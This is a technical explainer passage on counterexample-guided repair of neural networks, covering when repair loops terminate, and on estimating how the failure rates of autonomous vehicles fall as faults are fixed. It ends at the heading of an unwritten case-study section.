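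A box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, so a verifier that always returns the worst corner has at most $2^n$ possible counterexamples. It can't return the same one twice, because every later repair has to give an acceptable output there. The loop must therefore end after at most $2^n$ repairs.

The same reasoning covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron (a sigmoid's output follows an S-shaped curve). The output may bend as one input increases, but it never switches between rising and falling, so there is still a worst case at a corner.

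The output of a network with several neurons can switch between falling and rising as an input increases. The toy steering controller described earlier calculates $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which falls to zero at $x = 0$, the middle of its input range, and rises on both sides. If a property required an output of at least 0.1, the worst violation would be at that midpoint, not at either end. Retraining can also move the worst point, so the verifier has infinitely many possible counterexamples and the argument from corners no longer works.

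### One model, two verifiers

The choice of verifier matters even for a model with a single weight. In the smallest example from Boetius and colleagues, the model is

$$f_\theta(x) = \theta - x \quad \text{for } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Its output must not be negative, and $J(\theta) = |\theta|$, so the weight should be as close to zero as possible. The correct repair is $\theta = 1$.

The loop starts at $\theta = 0$. A verifier that looks for the worst case returns $x = 1$, where the output is −1. The smallest weight that fixes this is 1. With that weight, the verifier finds no further violation, so the loop ends after one repair.

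Most available verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may be a mild one. Suppose such a verifier returns $x = 1/6$. This is a real counterexample, since the output there is −1/6, and the smallest repair sets $\theta$ to 1/6. The loop could then continue like this:

| Repair | Counterexample | Output there before the repair | $\theta$ after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
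| 2 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/10 | −1/20 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | −1/30 | 1/3 |

The counterexample in round $N$ is $1/2 - 1/(N+2)$. Every counterexample is genuine and every repair works, but each repair corrects the model only as far as the input that prompted it. The weight rises in every round but never reaches 1/2, so after a million repairs the model still violates the property on more than half of its inputs.

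A safety margin would end this loop. Suppose each repair had to make the output at least 0.01 at every listed counterexample. The weight would then be at least 0.01 above the last counterexample, and the next counterexample would have to be larger than the weight. Since the counterexamples lie between 0 and 1, there could be at most 100 repairs.

The same idea applies whenever the satisfaction function never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input, whatever weights the repairs produce, and each repair leaves a margin $m$ at the old counterexamples. A new counterexample has a satisfaction value below zero, so it must lie more than $m/L$ away from all the old ones. A bounded input set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end whichever verifier is used, even one that returns mild counterexamples.

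This argument holds only if step 1 succeeds every time and a single $L$ holds for all the repaired networks. The basic loop does not stop the weights from growing, and $L$ can grow with them. The limit on the number of rounds is also enormous. With five inputs between 0 and 1 and a spacing of 0.01, there is room for about ten billion counterexamples.

### Unbounded inputs and the open case

When the inputs have no limits, the loop can run for ever even if the verifier always finds the worst case. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small network that has to satisfy

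$$\max(0,\, \theta - x) + \max(0,\, -\theta) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every number } x$$

The objective is to minimize $J(\theta) = \max(0, -\theta)$, which is positive for negative weights and zero for all others. Setting $\theta = -1$ solves the problem, since the second term is then 1 for every $x$.

The loop never finds this solution, because every round moves the weight further from it. The loop can start at $\theta = 0$, where $x = 0$ is one of the worst inputs and makes the left side zero. Both $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$ would fix that input, but only $\theta = 1$ incurs no penalty. At $\theta = 1$ the verifier can return $x = 1$, and the repair with the smallest penalty is then $\theta = 2$.

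The example is contrived, and some training methods would get stuck on it instead of running forever. Real sensors also have limits, and the properties that matter in practice, such as those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks or for small changes to an image, have bounded input sets.

For ordinary networks on bounded input sets, Boetius and colleagues could prove neither that the cycle always ends nor that it can continue forever. The termination proof for linear models does not carry over, because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move after each repair. The proof of non-termination relies on counterexamples that grow without bound, which a bounded input set rules out.

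Later work does not appear to have settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to learned controllers and still says it has no general guarantee of termination. According to Boetius and colleagues, termination is guaranteed for one special type of network, but only with two-dimensional inputs. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) describes other methods that provably repair a network, but they work only on piecewise-linear networks, and only for a given set of faulty inputs or of faulty regions where the network is linear.

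### Finite but too large to search

If the input set is finite and every repair succeeds, the loop must end, because each round permanently fixes the failure on at least one input until none are left. Boetius and colleagues note that the termination results for program synthesis, in which software writes programs through a similar loop, apply only to finite input sets.

A digital input can take only a finite number of values. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits has about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1, so even the unhelpful verifier in the one-weight example would run out of counterexamples.

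The guarantee is true but has no practical use for camera images. The one-megapixel frame described at the start has three million colour values and about $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$ possible versions. A computer that repaired a billion of them every second for a billion years would get through about $3 \times 10^{25}$. An input space is effectively unbounded when it is infinite or, like this one, finite but too large to list or sample densely. The theorem for linear models has the same weakness on images, because a box with three million inputs has about $10^{900{,}000}$ corners.

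These numbers are upper limits. A real loop could end much sooner, because one repair usually changes the output for many inputs at once. If the engineers retrain the school-bus detector on a few hundred clips of LED buses, it will probably handle most other LED-bus clips too. This generalisation is the best reason to expect repair to make progress, but no theorem establishes how far a given repair will generalise, and the repair can also change the output for inputs that the old model handled correctly.

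Step 2 is also a problem for the detector because no verifier can handle its full-size video. The engineers have to look for counterexamples with test drives, simulators and search programs instead, so their loop can stop before they have found them all.

### Giving up conditions until a proof succeeds

Another way to guarantee that the cycle ends is to change the permitted conditions instead of the model. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes during its approach.

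The network and the calculation together are far beyond what verification tools can handle. The proof relies instead on a perception contract, which limits how far the estimate may be from the truth in each position. The loop runs as follows:

1. Sample images under the permitted lighting and fit a limit that a chosen share of the estimates respect.
2. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach if all its estimates respected the limit.
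3. If all these positions are inside the boxes, the proof succeeds. If at some moment all of them are outside, report a counterexample. Otherwise, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove some lighting conditions, and repeat.

This loop has to end because it always keeps one nominal lighting condition and shrinks the range of other conditions towards it. The calculated positions then shrink towards a single flight path, which is either inside the boxes or outside them. The theorem excludes borderline paths and assumes that the fitted limit approaches the network's actual estimates as the lighting range narrows. Li and colleagues support this assumption with an experiment, not a proof.

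For one range of starting positions, the loop ended with a proof after 12 rounds. It had removed most of the dim lighting and a patch of nearly normal brightness in which sun glare hid the runway points, a combination that engineers might easily have missed. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions stayed in the boxes, while eight of ten under the removed conditions did not. For another range of starting positions, the loop ended with a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

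Li and colleagues also tested a drone that had to fly through a series of gates in fog and poor light. The proof took 23 rounds. All 20 test flights under the remaining conditions succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights under other conditions failed.

The proofs guarantee less than they appear to. The landing proof assumes that the estimates always satisfy the contract, but only 92.4 percent of the sampled estimates did. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 percent. Li and colleagues add that the guarantee is meaningful only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use.

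Ending the loop this way also means that the aircraft can no longer land by camera in the conditions that the loop removed. As with any narrowed operating domain, the loop can remove only conditions that someone has named, which in the landing study were the brightness and the angle of the sun.

### How repair works out on small networks

Boetius and colleagues also ran the loop on four kinds of small network, once with a verifier that finds the worst case and once with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample. The table gives the share of repairs that ended with a proof:

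| Task | Repairs attempted | Worst-case verifier | First-counterexample verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 34 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Finding entries in a database | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Predicting particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

The verifier with the worse theoretical properties did at least as well on every task. Finding the worst case usually saved some rounds on the larger networks, but each search took so long that several repairs hit the three-hour limit. The other failures happened because training could not remove the counterexamples already found. No repair took unusually many rounds, so the endless sequence in the one-weight example seems to be rare in practice. This may be because the repair method requires a margin of 0.0001 at each counterexample.

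Repair did little damage to ordinary performance. The typical repaired ACAS Xu network gave the same advice as the original on 99.6 percent of more than 24 million test inputs. One repaired network is listed at only 14.5 percent, but this may be a misprint, because its scores had changed no more than those of other networks.

The properties were small as well. Each digit repair covered slight changes to 25 images, and Boetius and colleagues say that specifications of this size have no practical relevance. The collision-prediction network has 20 neurons. These results are good evidence that the loop tends to end for small networks with a few fixed properties, but they provide little evidence about a detector for street scenes.

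A loop can also end because no repair exists. In a separate experiment, Boetius and colleagues tried to repair the straight-line models that some database systems use to predict where an entry is stored. Each prediction had to be within 100 places of the correct position. Their exact method finds a repair whenever there is one, and it succeeded for 72 percent of the models, so no straight line could meet the requirement for the other 28 percent. When they relaxed the limit to 150 places, 97 percent succeeded. When no repair exists, more rounds won't help, and engineers have to choose a more flexible model or accept a weaker requirement.

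### One round of repair on TaxiNet

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports a repair of TaxiNet, a larger component used for aircraft taxiing. The researchers had no verifier for it, so they searched for failures in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The original network met this requirement in 55 percent of runs.

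The researchers then looked for causes and found that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, near a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings, and on clear afternoons. They suspected that the afternoon errors came from the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The failed runs succeeded when they replaced the network's estimates with the true values, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

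They retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original one:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New, chosen at random from varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, spread evenly over the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, concentrated on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

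Retraining on varied images removed the failures linked to the time of day and the clouds, but not those at the crossing. Even the network retrained on many images of the crossing typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway, though its overall score was the highest.

In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had scored 82 percent, using 20 percent more images. Its overall score rose to 85 percent when the extra images showed varied conditions, but fell to 73 percent when they all showed the crossing, a known failure, even though the old images were still in the training set.

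The study ran only one round of search and repair, so it can't show whether more rounds would have removed the remaining failures. It does show that real repair doesn't meet the termination proofs' assumption that each repair exactly fixes every listed counterexample. Retraining only reduces the average loss on the counterexamples, so old failures can survive a round or come back.

### Overfitting to counterexamples

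The choice of counterexamples can determine whether retraining helps. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. They looked for boundary cases, which are pairs of nearly identical starting states where the car stays on the road from one and leaves it from the other. In one pair, the car stayed on the road at about 24 kilometres an hour and left it at about 27.

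An autopilot with full knowledge of the track then drove from the failing states to show the correct steering, and the researchers added these recordings to the original training data. They compared their own search method, GenBo, with a simpler evolutionary search. These are the success rates of their best network on the training track and on some of the eight new tracks:

| Track | Before retraining | After retraining on GenBo's cases | After retraining on the simpler search's cases |
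|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Track 2 | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Track 3 | 56% | 72% | 0.1% |
| Track 5 | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Track 7 | 23% | 78% | 40% |
| Average of all eight new tracks | 19% | 33% | 20% |

With the simpler search, success on track 3 fell from 56 percent to almost zero, while the average barely changed. A regression test on the training track would not have detected this drop, because every version scored 100 percent there. GenBo's cases never lowered success on any track, but success on several tracks stayed at or near zero.

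The number of cases may explain part of the difference. For this network, GenBo found about six boundary pairs per search and the simpler method found fewer than one, so the second retraining may have had very one-sided data. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) describes one-sided data as a general weakness of methods that search greedily for the worst or most likely failure. Such searches tend to return similar counterexamples, and a policy trained on them overfits and becomes less robust.

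Dawson and colleagues also warn that a list of past failures goes out of date, because repairing a policy changes the situations in which it is likely to fail. A car that passes every test built from last year's failures may fail in new ways that nobody has looked for, and passing could make the engineers overconfident.

Their method keeps a population of candidate policies and a population of failures. In each round, it adjusts the policies to handle the current failures, then searches for failures of the adjusted policies. The search weighs how likely a situation is against how much harm it causes, which produces a more varied set of failures than looking only for extremes. In hardware experiments, they report up to a fivefold improvement in safety for a policy that steers by camera.

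They also prove that the method's random sampling converges to a target distribution of policies and failures as the number of samples grows. This does not mean that the cycle ends. The target distribution gives higher probability to policies that perform well across the sampled failures, but it can include policies that still fail somewhere.

### New inputs start the loop again

If the engineers had finished a repair loop for the school-bus detector before the LED buses arrived, the proof would cover only the old input set. They would have to add the new buses to that set and start another loop.

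A change in the law is harder to handle. If drivers also had to stop for amber lamps, some counterexamples on the list would have the wrong required answer, and the engineers would have to remove or reverse them. The termination proofs rely on the property staying fixed and the list only growing, so progress made under the old law may not carry over.

Even if every cycle of finding and repairing failures ends, the work as a whole ends only if new things stop appearing. Suppose each new kind of vehicle takes six releases to handle, at six weeks per release, for a total of 36 weeks. If one new kind appears each year, the engineers are up to date for the other 16 weeks. If two appear, the engineers have 72 weeks of work every year and fall further behind each year, unless they can handle several kinds in the same release.

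The engineers may still be able to keep the cars acceptably safe while they are behind on repairs. Whether they can depends on how often the cars encounter a failure that nobody has fixed yet, which the number of repair rounds does not measure.

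## How quickly unseen failures run out in operation

Engineers who cannot verify a detector on every input can still repair the causes of failures that cars encounter in ordinary driving. As they do, the failure rate should eventually fall below its target. How long this takes depends on how many faults the system has and how rarely each one causes a failure.

### A bound for a finite number of faults

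In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a limit on the remaining failure rate that holds however rare or common each fault's failures are. Suppose a fault causes $\lambda$ failures per hour on average, and engineers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that the fault is still present after $t$ hours of use is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

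$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

After a million hours, faults of different rarity contribute very different amounts:

| Average time between the fault's failures | Chance that it is still present | Expected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 10 |

Engineers have almost certainly removed the commonest fault, and the rarest seldom causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between, at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(et)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. No single fault can contribute more than that, so $N$ faults together give

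$$\text{failure rate after } t \text{ hours} \le \frac{N}{et}$$

With 100 faults and a million hours of use, the expected rate is at most 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours. Ten times as much use lowers this limit tenfold. Lowering it to $10^{-9}$ per hour would take about 37 billion hours, so it can't be used to show that a system meets the failure rates often required for safety-critical systems.

The true rate is usually below the bound, because it reaches the bound only if every fault has the worst possible rate at that moment. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about 4.2 times too high.

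### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The number of faults is finite, and engineers have a good estimate of it.
- Engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and the correction does not affect other faults.
- People keep using the system in the same way, so each fault's failure rate stays the same.

Violating the second assumption often has a limited effect. If engineers need ten failures to diagnose each fault, the bound is ten times higher but still falls as $1/t$. If a correction introduces a new fault, the same formula applies to that fault, with $t$ counted from the day of the correction.

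The bound also works when conditions of use change in a regular cycle, once the system has been through the full cycle. Suppose a car spends half its time in summer conditions and half in winter conditions, and each season can trigger a different half of the faults. Each season then has half the faults and half the hours, so the ratio $N/t$ is unchanged. However, the first winter can bring a burst of failures, because summer driving did nothing to remove the faults that winter triggers.

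The LED buses are a different kind of change because they are new to the roads. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat reliability as depending on both the software and how people use it. A detector's inability to read LED lamp bars causes no failures until a district buys such buses, so the hours driven before then provide no evidence about that fault.

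Failures never run out if new faults keep arriving. For example, if changes in the city create ten new faults a year and engineers remove each one after its first failure, the fleet will in the long run have about ten such failures a year, however many miles it has already driven.

The number of faults is the hardest assumption to justify for a learned component. For conventional software, engineers can estimate it from the number of lines of code. A neural network has no comparable list of instructions, and it isn't clear whether missing every LED bus counts as one fault or as several that depend on distance and light.

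Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from conventional software. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were at least as long as predicted. The worst exception came from a faulty bug fix and had little effect on later reliability. A telephone switching system sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but its reliability dropped after extensive use, apparently because the operator was installing switches at new sites. For the field data, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed about 1.5 times as many faults as had already been found, so these comparisons don't test whether engineers could have estimated the number of faults before release.

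### When rare faults are too numerous

The calculation can also handle an unlimited number of faults. Let $\sigma(\lambda)$ describe how many faults there are at each failure rate. Adding up their contributions gives

$$\text{failure rate after } t \text{ hours} = \int_0^\infty \sigma(\lambda)\, \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare faults are so numerous that their combined effect remains large. Take $\sigma(\lambda) = c\lambda^{-3/2}$, where $c$ is a constant. Each time the failure rate drops a hundredfold, faults become ten times as numerous within a range of the same proportions. That group contributes a tenth as much to the total, so the total is finite above any starting rarity, although the number of faults is infinite. The integral then gives

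$$\text{failure rate after } t \text{ hours} = c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{t}}$$

A hundredfold increase in experience now reduces the rate only tenfold, and cutting it to a thousandth takes a million times as much experience. The rate still approaches zero, so engineers could in principle reach any target, but perhaps not within the life of the fleet.

The square root comes from this particular tail. With $\sigma(\lambda) = c\lambda^{-7/4}$, rare faults are even more numerous, and a hundredfold increase in experience cuts the rate by a factor of only 3.2. In the extreme case that Bishop and Bloomfield describe, with infinitely many infinitely small faults, removing the faults that appear does not lower the rate.

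Engineers can check whether the failure rate is falling slowly by multiplying the current rate by the total hours of use. If the rate falls as $1/t$, this product stays constant. If the rate falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the product rises tenfold when the hours increase a hundredfold. Bishop and Bloomfield cite observations of conventional software in which the product kept rising. The product also rises at first when there are finitely many faults, so these observations don't prove that the faults are unlimited.

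Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report earlier findings that the failure rates of faults in conventional software follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The rates can differ by many orders of magnitude, but the number of very rare faults is limited, and the resulting bound is less pessimistic than $N/(et)$. Whether faults in learned components follow the same distribution is an open question.

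### Two worlds with the same failure rate

The engineer Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that driving has a heavy tail. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary worlds, in both of which an automated car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

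The developer tests the car for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and fixes every surprise the car meets. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, the car meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the world with 100,000 kinds, the car meets only about 1 percent of them, so fixing those raises the average distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

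Bishop and Bloomfield's bound applies in both worlds but is useless in the second. For 100,000 faults and a billion miles, it allows a failure every 27,000 miles, which is far worse than the car's performance before testing. A finite number of faults therefore guarantees little about reliability if that number is large enough.

Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if surprises have a heavy tail, simply driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. The car also has to cope with novelty and recognise when it is facing a surprise. Liu and Feng, in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), likewise call the seemingly endless low-probability cases a critical bottleneck to human-level safety.

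Rare cases can involve only ordinary objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, but at the portable one it has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs without containing these combinations, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

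### Replies to the heavy-tail argument

One reply is that many rare cases are harmless, such as when a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different stop sign. Abrecht and colleagues also note that a network can respond correctly to an input unlike any it was trained on, although a steady supply of such inputs makes errors more likely.

Koopman's two worlds already count only unsafe surprises, so this reply doesn't change his arithmetic, but it does matter for estimating the real rate. If a car meets something unfamiliar every 10,000 miles and one in 1,000 of those encounters is dangerous, it meets a dangerous one every 10 million miles. But if the dangerous cases are as widely spread as the harmless ones, their rate falls just as slowly.

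A stronger reply is that learned models generalise, so one repair can fix many kinds of surprise. In the world with 100,000 kinds, the result after a billion miles depends heavily on how many kinds each repair fixes:

| Kinds fixed by each repair | Average distance between unsafe surprises after a billion miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million miles |
| 10 | 1.1 million miles |
| 100 | 2.7 million miles |
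| 1,000 | 22 billion miles |

If each repair fixes 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds behave like 100 groups, and the second world behaves like the first. The argument therefore depends on how far repairs generalise. Training on a few hundred LED buses could plausibly fix the detector for thousands of combinations of bus, street and light. But extra training on the runway crossing lowered TaxiNet's overall score, and Koopman adds that training on a known rare case may not even fix that case.

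Large fleets also gain experience quickly. Ten thousand cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 2.2 billion miles a year. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, they would encounter nearly all of them within months. In the world with 100,000 kinds, more than a third would still be unseen after 100 billion miles, which would take the fleet about 46 years to drive. The fleet would also have about 2,200 unsafe surprises in the first year.

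Simulators can provide some experience without putting anyone at risk. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) point out that most miles on the road contain no difficult cases and so add nothing to validation. They trained a simulated pedestrian to vary its walking speed to bring an approaching car closer than a safe stopping distance. Because this kind of search concentrates on difficult cases, the share of scenarios that the car passes isn't an estimate of its failure rate on the road. Koopman objects that simulation tests only things somebody has thought of.

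Koopman concedes that engineers don't need to find every rare case, only enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. This forecast is his judgement and doesn't follow from the arithmetic, which shows only that a heavy tail could make it ineffective to fix failures one case at a time. A slide from his 2018 talk has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

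### Estimating the chance of something new

Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have missed without knowing how many kinds of event exist. The method takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the cars log $n$ unusual events and engineers sort them into kinds. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

$$\text{chance that the next event is of an unseen kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

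If 30 kinds of failure each appear once in a log of 400 events, the chance that the next event is of a kind not yet seen is about 7.5 percent. This estimate doesn't use the number of kinds that appear several times.

To see why it works, let $p_i$ be the share of events that belong to kind $i$. The expected chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

because kind $i$ has to be absent from $n$ events and then appear. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n+1$ events is

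$$(n+1)\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

because the single appearance can come at any of $n+1$ positions. Dividing the second expression by $n+1$ gives the first, and for a long log the difference between $n$ and $n+1$ is negligible. Nothing in the argument requires a finite number of kinds.

The estimate can distinguish Koopman's two worlds. If the cars log every surprise, including repeats of kinds that engineers have already fixed, each log contains about 1,000 events after a billion miles. In the world with 100 kinds, almost every kind has appeared several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 99 percent.

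Engineers can divide $f_1$ by the hours of driving to estimate how often the cars will meet an unseen kind of event. If the 400 events came from 200,000 hours, this should happen about 1.5 times per 10,000 hours. The rate measures how often new kinds appear, not how much harm they cause. It also depends on how finely engineers sort the events, and would rise if they treated each colour of bus as a separate kind. The log has to include events that the cars failed to notice, but a detector that confidently mislabels a bus may leave no entry.

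The estimate becomes unreliable after a shift because the formula assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the logged ones. Suppose a log of 400 stopped buses contains ten designs, each seen 40 times, so the estimated chance of a new design is zero. The next week, the district replaces 5 percent of its buses with LED models. The chance that the next bus has an unseen design is now 5 percent, and the engineers could not have predicted this from the old log. They can start a new log after the change, but its estimate will be rough because the log will be short.

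### What driving records show

Disengagements, when automated driving stops and a human driver takes over, provide the closest thing to a public measurement of the tail of rare failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement records in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. These models extrapolate a trend in past failures to predict later ones.

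In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues report that the models work well for predicting disengagements and planning road tests. They also cite a study by Banerjee and co-authors in which disengagements per mile fell as several companies' cars accumulated mileage over three years, though the rates stayed above the manufacturers' targets. This is evidence that disengagements become less frequent as experience grows and faults are repaired.

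There is much less evidence that the danger fell at the same rate as disengagements. A nervous safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one may miss a dangerous situation that ends well by luck. Drivers may also trust the car more as it improves and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss more problems.

A trend over many software versions can also hide a bad version. If nine updates each reduce the failure rate and the tenth doubles it, the fitted curve will still slope downwards until new failures arrive. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating the trend to decide whether the current version is safe.

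A total rate of disengagements counts new kinds of event together with repeats of old ones, so it can't show how heavy the tail is. Better evidence would come from logs in which engineers sort events into kinds and record how often each kind recurs. Without such data, a heavy tail in driving remains an assumption, though a reasonable one to plan for.

### Why a repair resets the test evidence

Each repair produces a new version of the software, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if the vehicle ran the version the claim is about. A reliability growth model may provide evidence that a new version is better, but each version still needs some road testing because not every update improves reliability.

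Frequent repair can therefore make it impossible to show that a fleet is safe. Suppose 1,000 cars drive day and night at 25 miles an hour and receive a new version every six weeks. Each version covers about 25 million miles. If nobody dies, the $3/n$ bound shows only that the death rate is probably below one per 8.4 million miles. That limit is 11 times the rate for human drivers in the United States, and the count of miles restarts at zero with the next release.

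Engineers need a way to count part of the old evidence after the repair. Discarding all of it seems wasteful if the repair changed only how the detector handles LED lamps, but retraining can cause errors in unrelated cases, so keeping all of it would be reckless.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. When few or no failures have been seen, the result depends strongly on the prior, and engineers can seldom justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, they supply only a few statements they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

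In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before road testing, engineers are 90 percent confident that the car meets this target, perhaps because simple, verified safety systems back up the learned components. They want to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

The least favourable prior puts the 90 percent exactly at the target and the other 10 percent just above the human death rate. The odds that the car meets the target are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. The evidence must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely if the car meets the target as if it is slightly worse than a human. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car that meets the target would have a 99 percent chance of such a record, compared with 47 percent for a car at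 the human rate.

The standard calculation requires 275 million miles, so the prior confidence reduces the requirement by about 200 million. That confidence has to be well founded, though. Engineers who start with only 10 percent confidence that the car meets the target need 476 million miles. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the standard method limits how often a car that misses the target would pass the test, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that the tested car meets the target.

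For a new version, engineers also state how confident they are that it is no worse than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death in the old version, the new version needs this much further driving without a death to support the same claim:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

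One percent of doubt about the comparison between the old and new versions requires 19 million miles. With 20 percent doubt, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, because the old version began with 90 percent confidence that it met the target. Confidence in the new version comes only from comparing it with the old one.

Beyond a certain point, each extra mile driven by the old version increases the miles that the new version needs. If the old version drives an enormous distance without a death, the best explanation may be that it was almost perfect. The doubt about the new version is that it may be worse than the old one, and an almost perfect predecessor leaves plenty of room for that.

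Engineers therefore need good evidence for the comparison itself. As a rough guide, the $3/n$ bound suggests that a track record alone would support 99 percent confidence only after about 300 similar updates, none of which made the car worse. At one release every six weeks, that would take about 35 years. Regression tests, simulation and limits on what retraining can change could support the claim sooner, but someone has to show how much confidence each justifies.

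Engineers can also use this method to apply evidence from one set of conditions to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and engineers are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit of further winter evidence levels off. They omit the proof, so the figure is best read as an illustration of scale.

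Driving conditions improve from winter to summer. When LED buses arrive, engineers have no similar reason to believe that conditions are no worse than before, so the miles already driven are much weaker evidence. Failures may also cluster, with several on the same foggy morning, but the calculations above treat every mile as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where engineers doubt this independence, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than isolated ones.

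### More reports at a lower failure rate

People outside the company usually see reports of individual failures, and the number of reports depends on mileage as well as on safety. Suppose a fleet improves while it expands:

| Period | Miles driven | Failures per million miles | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 million | 4 | 40 |
| After | 100 million | 1 | 100 |

The failure rate has fallen fourfold, but mileage has grown tenfold, so there are 2.5 times as many reports. A newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that the cars were getting worse. Readers could also make the opposite mistake, because a company that parks half its fleet will receive fewer reports even if the remaining cars are no safer.

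With a heavy tail, failure reports can rise simply because the fleet is growing. If the failure rate per mile falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the fleet's total mileage, and that mileage doubles every year, the number of failures rises by about 41 percent a year even though each mile gets safer. The rate is the right measure of whether repairs work, while the count matters to a city deciding how much total risk to accept on its streets.

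Failure rates estimated from small counts are also unreliable. Suppose reports fall from four in one period to one in the next, with equal mileage in each. Even if the true rate had not changed, at least four of five independent failures would fall in the first period about 19 percent of the time. One month with few reports after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. If the school-bus fleet counts failures per mile, its failure rate will drop in July because schools are closed. Counting failures per stopped school bus would show that the detector hasn't changed.

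## Repeated software repairs in a robotaxi fleet, 2025 to 2026

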